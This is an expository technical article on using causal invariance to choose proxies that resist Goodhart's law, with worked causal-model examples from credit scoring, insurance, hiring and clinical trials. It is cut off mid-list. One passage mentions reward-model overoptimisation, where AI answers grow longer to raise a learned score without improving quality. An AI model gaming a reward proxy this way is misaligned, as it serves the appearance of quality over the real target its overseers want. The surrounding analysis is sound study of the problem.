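# Invariance-based criteria for choosing proxies that resist manipulation

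## Proxies, interventions and the idea of invariance

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a target that is hard to measure. A lender who wants to know whether an applicant will repay looks at a credit score, and a search company that wants to know whether a page is useful looks at the words on it. Many proxies track their target closely until someone has a reason to manipulate them. This failure is usually called Goodhart's law. Work in causal statistics offers one way to find proxies that might hold up better, which is to choose those whose relationship to the target stays the same across different settings. A relationship that survives many changes may reflect how the target comes about, and so may also survive optimisation.

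*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a car insurer that sets premiums by predicting how likely a customer is to file a claim. Its formula uses the car's colour and number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features affect them. A customer can try different answers on the insurer's website and see how the quote changes. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the true risk. Choosing a different colour may also lower the predicted risk, but it doesn't change how likely the customer is to file a claim.

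The *target*, written $Y$, is the quantity the designer cares about, here whether the customer files a claim. The *designer* is whoever chooses the proxy, here the insurer. The *proxy* is a measured variable, or a function of several, used in place of the target. The *optimiser* is the person, firm or AI system that acts to raise the proxy. (Insurance customers want to lower their predicted risk, which is equivalent to raising a predicted safety score.) Raising the proxy without raising the target is *gaming*, as when a customer switches colour. Raising the proxy by raising the target is *improvement*, as when a customer adds safety features.

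Real cases are often less clear-cut than car colour, because a proxy that people can game may still carry useful information. US credit scores have traditionally counted accounts on which the applicant is only an "authorised user", someone who may spend on a card without owing the bill. As Kühne and colleagues recount, "credit repair" companies sell places on a stranger's old, well-kept account for $1,000 to $2,000. The account's history enters the applicant's record, but the applicant's habits don't change. By one estimate, a single such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" ones into a higher band. FICO, the score developer, announced in 2007 that it would exclude these accounts from its next model. It then settled for giving them less weight, after warnings that leaving them out might break a rule obliging lenders to consider accounts that spouses share. Excluding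 the accounts also makes predictions noticeably worse for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own, about whom the score's designer has little other information.

### Causal models and environments

The insurer cannot tell colour from safety features by looking at correlations, since both have one. What separates them is the direction of cause and effect, and the standard tool for writing that down is a *structural causal model*: a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and some noise. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, work through a small one. With the letters changed, it reads

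$$X := N_X, \qquad Y := X + N_Y, \qquad W := Y + 5X + N_W$$

where the three $N$ terms are independent normal noise with mean zero and variance one. The sign $:=$ marks a direction: changing something on the right changes the left, never the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each cause to what it causes gives the causal graph, with arrows from $X$ to $Y$, from $X$ to $W$ and from $Y$ to $W$.

Take $Y$ as the target. Its *parents* are its direct causes, and here it has one, $X$. An *effect* of the target is a variable that the target causes, directly or through others, and $W$ is one. If $Y$ dropped out of the third equation, $W$ would still rise and fall with $Y$, because $X$ drives both of them, but it would then be only a *correlate*: a variable linked to the target through nothing more than a common cause. (Car colour is presumably a correlate, if it reflects something about the driver.)

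An *intervention* changes the equations of one or more variables and leaves the other equations as they were. The most direct kind fixes a variable at a value. Setting $W$ to 10 does not affect $Y$, whose average stays at 0, but setting $X$ to 2 moves the average of $Y$ to 2 and that of $W$ to 12. Softer interventions add noise to a variable or make it depend on new variables. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) allows any change of this sort that does not create a loop. That generality matters here because optimisers take other variables into account when they act. For example, a customer can choose a colour based on everything else on the form.

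An *environment* is a setting in which data arise, with its own distribution, understood as the result of an intervention. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives as examples ten countries and successive blocks of time in an economic series. The intervention need not be deliberate, and the analyst need not know which variables it affected. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) deals mostly with settings that differ for reasons nobody fully controls or understands.

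### The invariance principle

If nobody changes the equation that produces the target $Y$, then the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes (its parents) is the same under every intervention on other variables. In symbols, $P^e(Y \mid \text{parents of } Y)$ does not depend on the environment $e$. This is because the equation computes $Y$ from its parents and a draw of noise, and by assumption neither the equation nor the noise distribution has changed.

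In the small model, this means that $Y$ given $X = x$ is normal with mean $x$ and variance one, whatever anyone does to $X$ or $W$. The distribution of $Y$ given $W$ is not guaranteed to stay the same. The table below gives the mean squared error of three formulas for predicting $Y$, calculated from the three equations, before and after some interventions. Each formula is the best of its kind when nobody intervenes.

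| Formula for $Y$ | No intervention | $X$ set to 2 | Noise in $W$ ten times larger | $W$ set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $7W/38$ | 0.71 | 0.74 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| $W/2 - 2X$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25.25 | 35 |

Without interventions, the parent $X$ gives the worst predictions of the three. A designer who picks the most accurate formula on ordinary data will pick the last one, which is by far the most fragile. An optimiser who can hold $W$ up can also raise that formula's value by pushing $X$ down, which lowers the target $Y$. The formula that uses $X$ alone never becomes more or less accurate, and the only way to raise its value is to raise $X$, which raises $Y$. Bühlmann connects this to worst cases in general. For linear formulas, the causal coefficients minimise the largest squared error over all environments that leave the target's equation unchanged, however large the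 changes elsewhere.

The principle requires *all* the direct causes. Suppose the target were $W$, whose parents are $X$ and $Y$, and the designer recorded only $X$. On ordinary data, $W$ rises by 6 for each unit of $X$, 5 of them directly and 1 through $Y$. Once someone fixes $Y$, $W$ rises by only 5. A cause of the target can therefore have an unstable relationship with it when another cause is missing from the record. Peters and colleagues warn that using indirect causes in place of direct ones can create the same problem. Hidden variables that influence both the target and its recorded causes can also break the invariance.

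The principle allows the target's own distribution to change, and it should change when the target's causes do, because that is how the target improves. Stable predictions are also not always equally accurate everywhere. Kühne and colleagues note that if the target is a function of its parents plus independent noise, the squared error of the parent-based prediction equals the variance of that noise, whatever the optimiser does. But if the noise enters in a more complicated way, the optimiser can still steer towards parent values where the target is harder to predict.

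The idea comes from economics. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called an equation *autonomous* if it still holds when other equations in the system change. For example, the position of a car's throttle predicts its top speed very well on a flat, dry road, but that relationship depends on every other part of the car staying as it is, whereas the laws of friction do not. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, later made a related argument against the forecasting models that governments were using to choose policy. People base their decisions on what they expect, and policy changes what they expect, so a change of policy changes the equations in the model. This is now known as the Lucas critique. His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, suppliers see their own price, partly mistake general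 inflation for extra demand for their goods, and produce more. While average inflation holds steady, the data show a reliable link between inflation and output. A government that permanently raises inflation to exploit this link gets no lasting increase in output, because suppliers come to expect the higher rate. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well, but argued that good forecasts were no evidence about what a new policy would do.

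The invariance principle is hard to apply to Lucas's case because the target's own equation changes. Even measuring expectations would not fully solve this, because the size of suppliers' response depends on how volatile prices are in general, and policy can change that as well.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Charles Goodhart was also writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that a regularity found in past data tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Neither version explains why the regularity breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four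 mechanisms, and invariance is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

The *regressional* form arises from noise alone. If the proxy equals the target plus random error, then picking the cases with the highest proxy also picks cases with lucky errors, and the target is lower than the proxy suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising is useless or damaging depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and target, with long tails the dangerous case. Invariance doesn't help here, because a relationship can be perfectly stable and still noisy, like the row of ones in the table.

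In the *extremal* form, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. The designer may have fitted a straight line to a curve because the difference was too small to see in the original data. Or the relationship may change at a threshold, as with the wind gauges Manheim and Garrabrant mention, which read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can bear. Invariance helps only partly here. If the target's equation is fixed, it also holds at extreme values of the parents, but the designer has only *estimated* it where there were data. Kühne and colleagues say that learning outside that range takes further assumptions, which they do not supply.

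The *causal* form is the one that invariance fits best. It arises when someone acts on the system, as opposed to selecting among the cases it already contains. An insurer that only chose which existing cars to cover, with no customer reacting, would face the regressional and extremal forms and nothing else. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways for an action to break the link between target and proxy:

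- Acting on a cause that they share. A teacher drills general test-taking skills, which help on two different tests, and afterwards a pupil's score on one says less about the score on the other.
- Acting on a variable that lies between the target and the proxy, so that the target's influence no longer gets through.
- Setting the proxy directly, like a teacher who simply changes the grades.

These are all interventions on something other than the target, so the invariance principle covers them. A proxy made from all of the target's direct causes keeps its relationship with the target under each of these interventions. The problem that schools and insurers face can also arise with AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model, a program that learns to score an AI system's answers, could favour long answers because informative answers tend to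 be long. Selecting answers for high scores would then produce longer answers without improving their quality.

In the remaining form, the *adversarial* one, other agents cause the damage by pursuing their own goals. The usual example is the "cobra effect", named after a (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The insurer's customers are also adversarial, since the premium gives them a reason to influence the formula's result, and they can do so by changing the colour. Their case is also causal because of how they act, and invariance can deal with it in so far as they intervene on variables other than the target. Agents can also manipulate a proxy more subtly. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, an agent knows which proxy the designer will select on and arranges beforehand for the proxy's random error to correlate with the agent's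 goal. Selecting high scores then also favours that goal, and knowing the causes of the target gives the designer little protection against this.

Researchers are still studying how far causal structure determines whether a proxy resists manipulation. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi list causality as a central question in making Goodhart's law precise in *On the strength of goodhart's law*.

### From observed environments to an optimiser

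The argument so far has gone from causes to invariance: if we know the parents of the target, we can infer what will be stable. A designer usually wants to reason in the other direction. They don't know the causal graph, but they have data from several environments and want to build a proxy from whatever stays stable across them. Bühlmann notes that statisticians began working in this direction only recently, with invariant causal prediction (ICP), the procedure of Peters and colleagues. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx) are machine learning training objectives that encourage related kinds of stability.

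The reverse direction is much weaker. If all the environments are identical, every set of variables looks invariant and the designer learns nothing. A similar problem arises in the table's example if the recorded data come only from environments in which $X$ varied, because nobody yet had a reason to change $W$. The formula $W/2 - 2X$ would then have an error of 0.5 in every environment, so it would look as stable as the parent and twice as accurate, and no amount of further data of the same kind would count against it. If the designer then published the formula and somebody set $W$ to 10, the error would be 35.

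For this reason, Bühlmann distinguishes the environments in the data from a much larger collection in which the prediction has to work. REx explicitly assumes that the variation between training environments represents the variation to come, though later shifts may be larger. That assumption may be reasonable for countries or blocks of time. It is harder to justify for an optimiser, which creates a new environment after the designer has chosen the proxy and because of that choice. Kühne and colleagues warn that invariance across the training environments need not extend to those that appear after deployment. The designer therefore needs to know when stability across observed environments implies stability under optimisation.

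## Placing each candidate on the causal graph: causes, effects and correlates

A designer who has several candidate proxies can start by working out how each one relates to the target on the causal graph. It may cause the target, result from it, or merely share a cause with it. A small model with one variable of each kind shows why this matters:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2, \qquad Z := X_1 + N_Z$$

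The four noise terms are independent standard normal variables. $X_1$ is a cause of the target $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and $Z$ is a correlate. For a lender, $X_1$ might be an applicant's income, $Y$ their ability to repay, $X_2$ their record of paying past bills, and $Z$ the price of their car (assuming the car itself doesn't affect repayment).

On ordinary data, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself, with a mean squared error of 1, the variance of $N_Y$. The effect $X_2$ adds information about $N_Y$ that $X_1$ doesn't contain. Given $X_1$, $Y$ is normal with mean $X_1$ and variance 1, and $X_2$ measures $Y$ with noise of the same variance, so the best prediction from both is $(X_1+X_2)/2$, with an error of 0.5. The correlate $Z$ adds nothing once the designer has $X_1$. A designer who has only $Z$ predicts $Z/2$, with an error of 1.5.

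Now suppose an optimiser inflates $X_2$ by $b$. The target doesn't move, but the formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ rises by $b/2$, and its error becomes $0.5 + b^2/4$. Once $b$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, the error is above 1 and the designer would have done better to leave the effect out. The table gives the errors when the optimiser raises one variable by 2.

| Variable raised by 2 | Change in $Y$ | Error of $X_1$ | Error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | Error of $Z/2$ |
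|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $X_1$ (cause) | +2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| $X_2$ (effect) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $Z$ (correlate) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When the optimiser raises the cause, the target and the effect rise too, so the formula that uses both the cause and the effect stays exactly as accurate as before. An effect does harm only when somebody changes it directly. The correlate leads to errors in two rows. Raising $Z$ makes the formula overstate the target, and raising $X_1$ improves the target by twice as much as the formula predicts.

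The threshold of 1.41 assumes that everyone inflates by the same amount and that the designer doesn't react. A designer who knew $b$ could subtract $b/2$ from every prediction and get the old accuracy back. (An exam still ranks pupils correctly if coaching adds the same number of marks to every score.) But the designer can't subtract variation between people. If $b$ varies independently of everything else, the error after the correction is $0.5 + \mathrm{Var}(b)/4$. So gaming does more lasting damage when only some people can do it than when everyone does it equally.

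### Effects that are costly to fake

The table doesn't show which variable an optimiser will choose to raise. That depends largely on how easy each one is to raise, and the keywords meta tag was about as easy to fake as a proxy can be. The tag is a place in a web page's code where the author can list the page's topics, and visitors don't normally see it. An honest author's keywords depend on what the page is about, so they are informative. But an owner could also fill the tag with irrelevant words or a competitor's name without putting off readers. Google (2009) explained that it had started ignoring the tag in web ranking many years earlier because so many people abused it. Google still doesn't support the tag.

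Letters of recommendation are also effects, but they are much harder to fake. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, discuss a committee that wants to select PhD applicants for research ability. A letter doesn't cause research ability, but applicants can't easily alter one directly, so the easiest way to get a better letter may be to do better research. The committee can then use letters both to predict research ability and to encourage it.

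Yan and colleagues make this precise with the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, where $X_2$ equals $\alpha Y$ plus noise. The applicant has a fixed budget of effort. Raising $X_1$ by $a_1$ and faking an increase of $a_2$ in $X_2$ takes $a_1^2 + a_2^2$ of that budget. If the score is $X_2$ alone, the applicant's best split between real work and faking is $\alpha$ to 1. The target then gains $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ of the most the budget could have achieved, which is 10% when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 71% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Making the effect harder to fake helps in the same way as making it more responsive. If the effort needed for faking becomes $k a_2^2$, the split becomes $\alpha k$ to 1. A committee can't do much about how strongly letters respond to ability, but it can raise $k$, for example by requiring referees to send their letters directly.

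Combining the cause and the effect also discourages faking. Under the formula $(X_1+X_2)/2$ from the running example, raising $X_1$ by one unit raises the score by one unit, half directly and half through $X_2$, while faking one unit of $X_2$ raises the score by only half a unit. With equal quadratic costs, the optimiser therefore raises $X_1$ twice as far as it inflates $X_2$. When it has inflated $X_2$ by 1.41, it has also raised $X_1$, and with it the target, by 2.83.

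The costs of changing different variables can also interact. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the same chain with the same unit noise and a score that depends only on $X_2$. Suppose that changing the two variables by $a_1$ and $a_2$ costs $\tfrac12\left[(a_1-a_2)^2 + a_2^2\right]$, which makes it costly to move the effect out of line with the cause. The optimiser then raises both by one unit, and the target rises by one, even though the score does not depend on the cause. In general, the target changes by minus the interaction term in the cost. If work on one variable raises the cost of work on the other, the optimiser *reduces* $X_1$, and the target falls. That could happen if a job applicant polishes a CV in hours they would otherwise have spent learning to program.

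Using effects can therefore force the designer to choose between accuracy and improvement. Yan and colleagues prove that this conflict doesn't arise when every recorded variable is upstream of the target. In that case, one formula that uses only the target's parents is both the most accurate and the best at producing improvement. When effects are included, the trade-off can be large only if $N_Y$ is large, because otherwise the causes already predict the target well. Depending on the costs and coefficients, every accurate formula may produce almost no improvement, or a formula that uses only the effect may come close to the best possible accuracy and improvement. The designer can't determine which case applies from the graph alone and also needs to know the cost of faking.

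### Where "use the causes" goes wrong

Real causes can fail as proxies too, so using only causes is not always a safe choice when we don't know how hard each variable is to manipulate, as is often the case. The column for $X_1$ in the table never changes, but not every cause behaves this way. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) describes a good starting point, a line of work that divides variables into causal ones, which a person can change to become better qualified, and proxy ones, which only allow gaming.

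The cause may be one of several, and the optimiser may sacrifice the others. *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old story of Soviet factories that had to meet a target for the number of nails and responded with huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails really is a cause of their total economic value, along with size and strength. The essay argues that optimising a proxy doesn't produce a Goodhart effect without some more substantive assumption. In the nail factory, a limited supply of steel would be enough. Let

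$$Y := X_1 + 2V + N_Y$$

where $X_1$ stands for the number of nails and $V$ for their size, and suppose the factory can raise $X_1$ by one only by lowering $V$ by one. Each such step raises the proxy by one and lowers the target by one. The designer might see no warning of this in past data. If factories with higher counts simply had more steel, count and value would have risen together. Miller and colleagues mention a similar puzzle from the workplace, where rewarding employees for punctuality sounds like a way to raise productivity but the evidence suggests otherwise.

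A cause may also stop working outside its usual range, which Manheim and Garrabrant class as extremal. Suppose the true equation in the running example is $Y := \min(X_1, 2) + N_Y$, so $X_1$ has no further effect above 2. Only about 2% of ordinary cases lie above 2, so a straight line closely approximates the relationship in ordinary data. If an optimiser raises $X_1$ to 5, the line predicts about 4.9 when the true average is 2, and the squared error rises from about 1 to about 9.3. The optimiser has not faked the increase in $X_1$, but the effort spent raising it above 2 is wasted.

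Hidden confounding makes a cause look more powerful than it is. Let $U$ be an applicant's family wealth, which the lender doesn't record, with variance one, and let

$$X_1 := U + N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + U + N_Y.$$

In ordinary data, $Y$ rises by 1.5 for each unit of $X_1$, because a high $X_1$ is also a sign of a high $U$. When an applicant raises $X_1$ by one unit, $U$ does not change and $Y$ rises by only 1. The proxy still rewards improvement, but overstates it by 50%. If the direct effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ were weaker, $U$ would account for more of the relationship, and if $X_1$ had no direct effect, it would be another correlate.

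### When the designer sees only a record of the cause

A lender who wants to use income has only the number that the applicant wrote on a form. On the graph, true income causes both stated income and repayment. An applicant can raise the number on the form without earning more. Stated income is therefore in the same position as the correlate $Z$, even though it may seem natural to list it among the causes.

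A lie does more damage when the record has been reliable in the past, because the designer gives a reliable record more weight. Suppose the record equals $X_1$ plus noise with variance $v$. The best formula on ordinary data multiplies the record by $1/(1+v)$, so inflating the record by $b$ adds $b^2/(1+v)^2$ to the squared error. This is $b^2/4$ for a noisy record with $v = 1$ and rises to $b^2$ for a perfectly accurate one. Payslips and tax returns help by making it harder to lie, which is the same remedy as for any other effect.

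An accurate record can also be misleading. Driving style is presumably a real cause of accidents, and some insurers set premiums after monitoring a driver for a limited period. Kühne and colleagues cite evidence that people drive differently while the insurer is watching, which makes the predictions worse. A student can raise their class rank, one of Podimata's examples, by studying more or by moving to a school with weaker pupils. The rank is accurate in both cases, but only studying makes the student a stronger applicant.

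The best-documented case of this kind is the sale of authorised-user accounts, known as credit "piggybacking". The estimates of how many borrowers a single bought account moves up a category come from a simulation. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, took 232,467 US credit records from 2003 and added one account to each, opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit and a spotless payment history. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to resemble commercial ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score rose by 6.9 points. For people with two or fewer accounts of their own it rose by 19.4 points, and nearly half of the subprime borrowers in that group became near-prime. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies, only 7.9% did. (Avery and colleagues deliberately chose a very good account, so these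 figures are close to an upper limit, and they didn't try to estimate how many people actually buy such accounts.)

Authorised-user accounts originally had some predictive value because of who usually shares a card. The account holder may support the authorised user financially, or the authorised user may manage the household's money. A bought account involves neither connection. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt the model without any authorised-user accounts, a standard measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad ones fell only from 57.1 to 57.0. For most applicants, then, dropping the gameable variable barely weakens prediction. The exception is people with short or thin credit histories, for whom a bought account also works best.

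### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Clinical trials often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as blood pressure or tumour size that stands in for an outcome such as survival. Surrogates save time, and researchers often choose them because they seem to lie on the causal path to the outcome. One such surrogate was irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly, and the irregular beats could plausibly set off a fatal rhythm, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them.

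The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. It randomised patients only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats in a preliminary phase, so the proxy had already improved in all of them. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, accounted for 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

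*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes several causal graphs that can lead to failures of this sort. The surrogate may be a correlate that is not on the path from the disease to the outcome. The disease may act through several paths, of which the treatment blocks only one. Or the treatment may affect the outcome independently of the disease. CAST seems to be an example of the last case, since these drugs can themselves provoke dangerous rhythms.

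This case is awkward for any criterion based on invariance, because the invariance principle assumes that no intervention changes the target's own equation. Giving the drug does change it, since the drug is a new direct cause of death. Even a proxy made from all the causes of death among untreated patients could therefore fail. The designer would have to include the drug among the causes and run a trial like CAST to learn its effect.

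### How bad the failure is

Misplacing a proxy on the causal graph may slightly reduce accuracy, or it may make optimisation work against the target. Majka and colleagues find that a system that learns from causally related variables without taking their structure into account ends up with a proxy that conflicts with the true goal. They distinguish three structures in which this happens: ordinary confounding, a new one that they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading one that they adapt from earlier work.

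*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the severity of Goodhart's law using the discrepancy, which is the proxy minus the target. It looks at cases where the proxy exceeds a threshold $m$, and at how the target changes among them as $m$ rises. In the benign form, the proxy becomes less informative, but the target keeps rising towards its maximum. In the strong form, the target falls to its minimum.

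If the target and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the target varies more than the discrepancy, the outcome is always benign. This includes using $X_2$ as a proxy in the running example, where their formula puts the average target at about $2m/3$ for large $m$. Dependence between the target and the discrepancy changes how fast the average target rises with $m$, but it still rises. However, they also construct an example with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which the largest discrepancies tend to come with the lowest targets, so selecting for the highest proxy drives the target to zero.

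Their model covers only selection among existing cases, but an optimiser who acts to raise the proxy by sacrificing an omitted cause produces the same harmful pattern. The factories that report the most nails are then the ones that made the smallest nails. This can happen without any heavy tails in the original data, so a designer can't rule out severe damage by looking only at how the proxy was distributed before anyone had a reason to raise it.

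### When using only causes removes all error

In the running example, a causes-only proxy has an error of 1, and nothing the optimiser does can reduce it. Such a proxy can do much better on yes-or-no decisions. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study a bank that decides whom to lend to. In their example, income affects repayment. Education doesn't, but it helps predict repayment because a hidden variable, socioeconomic status, influences both.

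In a simple case, the bank can avoid all errors. Suppose an applicant repays exactly when $x + u \geq 0$, where $x$ measures income and the hidden $u$ is either 0 or 1. Anyone with $x$ of at least 0 repays, and anyone below $-1$ defaults. Between the two, the outcome depends on $u$, and Góis and colleagues call this the ambiguous region. Now suppose the bank approves everyone with $x \geq 0$, and each applicant is willing to raise their income by up to 1 to get the loan. Everyone in the ambiguous region then moves up to 0 and repays regardless of $u$. Those who remain below 0 started below $-1$ and would have defaulted, so the bank makes no mistakes. This still holds if applicants are willing to raise their income by more than the bank expected.

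If applicants were willing to move only half as far, the bank would wrongly reject those between $-1$ and $-0.5$ whose $u$ is 1. The theorem of Góis and colleagues extends the argument to several causes and more general outcomes. It requires that the ambiguous region be bounded, that applicants be willing to move far enough to leave it, and that raising the causes never make repayment less likely. If the bank also gave weight to education, applicants would have a reason to put effort into that instead, and some would get the loan and default.

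If chance also affects repayment, the guarantee is weaker. The error of the best causes-only classifier, measured by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong forecasts, then stays below a fixed bound however people adapt, whereas the error of one that also uses education can grow without limit. The bound requires that the hidden variable not influence the causes. If family background affected income as well as education, income would be a confounded cause of the kind described above. The causes-only classifier is also not necessarily more accurate, because it ignores the information that education carries about the hidden variable, just as using $X_1$ alone ignores the information that $X_2$ carries about $N_Y$. When people adapt little, losing this information can increase error more than gaming would.

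Góis and colleagues simulated datasets of 20,000 applicants and searched for the best linear classifier at each level of effort. The more effort applicants were willing to make, the less weight the best classifier gave to the non-causal variable, until it gave none. When applicants made more effort than the designer had planned for, only the causes-only classifier kept its accuracy. The data came from the same kind of model that the theorems assume, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real lending satisfies those assumptions.

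A rule that makes no errors can still burden applicants. Someone with $x = -0.5$ and $u = 1$ would have repaid the loan anyway, but must now raise their income to get it. Góis and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, applicants who care only about approval are worse off when the bank starts to anticipate their behaviour. Applicants can be better off if defaulting would hurt them enough, because the stricter rule keeps some of them from taking loans they can't repay.

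### Finding the direction of the arrows

All of this assumes the designer knows which variables are causes and which are effects, but ordinary data may not contain that information. In the running example, the chain $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$, with suitable coefficients and noise, produces the same joint distribution of the three variables as $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$. A designer who guessed from the strength of the correlations would wrongly choose $X_2$, which has a correlation of 0.82 with the target, over $X_1$, which has a correlation of 0.71.

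Miller and colleagues prove that rewarding improvement is at least as hard as working out the directions of the arrows in the causal graph. Suppose we have a procedure that takes the joint distribution of the variables and the costs of changing them, and returns either a scoring rule that raises the target on average or a report that none exists. Suppose we also know which pairs of variables are joined by an arrow, but not which way the arrows point. To find the direction between $A$ and $B$, we run the procedure with $B$ as the target, setting the cost of changing $A$ to zero and the cost of changing anything else prohibitively high. If $A$ causes $B$, some change to $A$ raises $B$, and the procedure returns a rule that rewards that change. If $B$ causes $A$, changing $A$ cannot affect $B$, so the procedure reports that no such rule exists. Repeating this for each arrow recovers the whole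 graph.

The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average of what it causes. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad class of models where each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. It can fail in other models. For example, if $Y$ equals $X$ times a random factor with mean zero, changing $X$ affects the spread of $Y$ but not its average.

They add that this is not a hardness result in the usual sense, because causal discovery is possible with experiments or suitable assumptions. Yan and colleagues show that a designer can also learn the graph from how people respond to a series of scoring rules. The theorem rules out a general method for rewarding improvement that avoids causal questions. Some methods that appear to avoid them assume the answers instead, for example by assuming that the evaluator already knows which kinds of effort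 help.

The theorem also assumes a more general procedure than most designers need. The procedure has to work for every choice of target and every pattern of costs, which is why it reveals every arrow. A lender with one target doesn't need to know whether income affects the price of an applicant's car or the reverse, as long as it knows which variables affect repayment and which of the others an applicant could change.

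## Choosing a set of variables when the causal graph is known

A lender who knows the causal graph and which variables an applicant can change still has to decide which variables to use. Nobody can game a formula that contains only the target's causes, but such a formula ignores the information in the target's effects. The applicant cannot change some of those effects, so the lender has little reason to exclude them.

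So far the running example has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$ that the applicant can inflate. Now add a second effect,

$$X_3 := Y + N_3,$$

where $N_3$ is standard normal and the applicant can't change $X_3$ except by changing $Y$. This might be the lender's own record of how the applicant repaid an earlier loan, whereas $X_2$ comes from a credit file that the applicant can pad. As before, all the noise terms have the same variance, so the best formula for any set that includes $X_1$ is a plain average of the variables in it. If the optimiser inflates $X_2$ by $b$, the average of all three rises by $b/3$ and its squared error becomes $1/3 + b^2/9$.

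| Inflation of $X_2$ | $X_1$ | $(X_1+X_3)/2$ | $(X_1+X_2)/2$ | $(X_1+X_2+X_3)/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.11 |

Including $X_3$ reduces the weight on $X_2$, so faking does less damage but still does some. The pair $X_1$ and $X_3$ has half the error of $X_1$ alone, whatever the optimiser does. Adding $X_2$ to that pair reduces the error further only when $b$ is below $\sqrt{1.5}$, about 1.22.

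### The prediction-intervention game

Kühne and colleagues turn this choice into a game. The designer moves first and commits to a formula $f$. The optimiser reads the formula, or tries it out with queries, and picks the intervention $e$ that best serves its own goal. The designer then bears the resulting error, $R_e(f)$. (Economists call a game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.) The designer wants to solve

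$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}^*(f)} R_e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}^*(f)$ contains the interventions that suit the optimiser best once it knows $f$. The maximum only matters if several suit it equally well, in which case the designer assumes the worst of them. The problem is hard because $\mathcal{E}^*(f)$ depends on $f$, so the designer can't test two formulas on the same future data.

The graph has an extra node $E$ with an arrow to every variable the optimiser can reach. $E$ has no arrow to $Y$, so the optimiser can affect the target only through the target's causes. The optimiser may fix the variables within reach or intervene on them in softer ways. The designer has to know which variables $E$ points to, but not what the optimiser wants or what each change costs. By contrast, in the models of Miller and of Yan discussed earlier, the designer has to know the costs or watch how people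 respond.

A lender deals with many applicants, each acting on their own circumstances. Kühne and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions on who knows what and when, these applicants together affect the designer exactly as a single optimiser would if it set a rule for the whole population.

### Building the stable blanket

A set of variables is *invariant* if the target has the same distribution given those variables under every intervention the optimiser can make. The parents of the target form one such set. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced a larger invariant set, the *stable blanket*, while looking for genes whose link to a known gene stays the same when the mice's diet changes.

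Kühne and colleagues illustrate it on a graph with five variables. $X_2$ causes $X_1$, and both cause $Y$. The target causes $X_3$ and $X_4$. $X_4$ also depends on $X_2$, and in turn causes $X_5$. The optimiser can reach $X_1$ and $X_4$. The designer then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the direct causes of the target, $X_1$ and $X_2$. $X_1$ stays in although the optimiser can reach it, because changing it changes the target.
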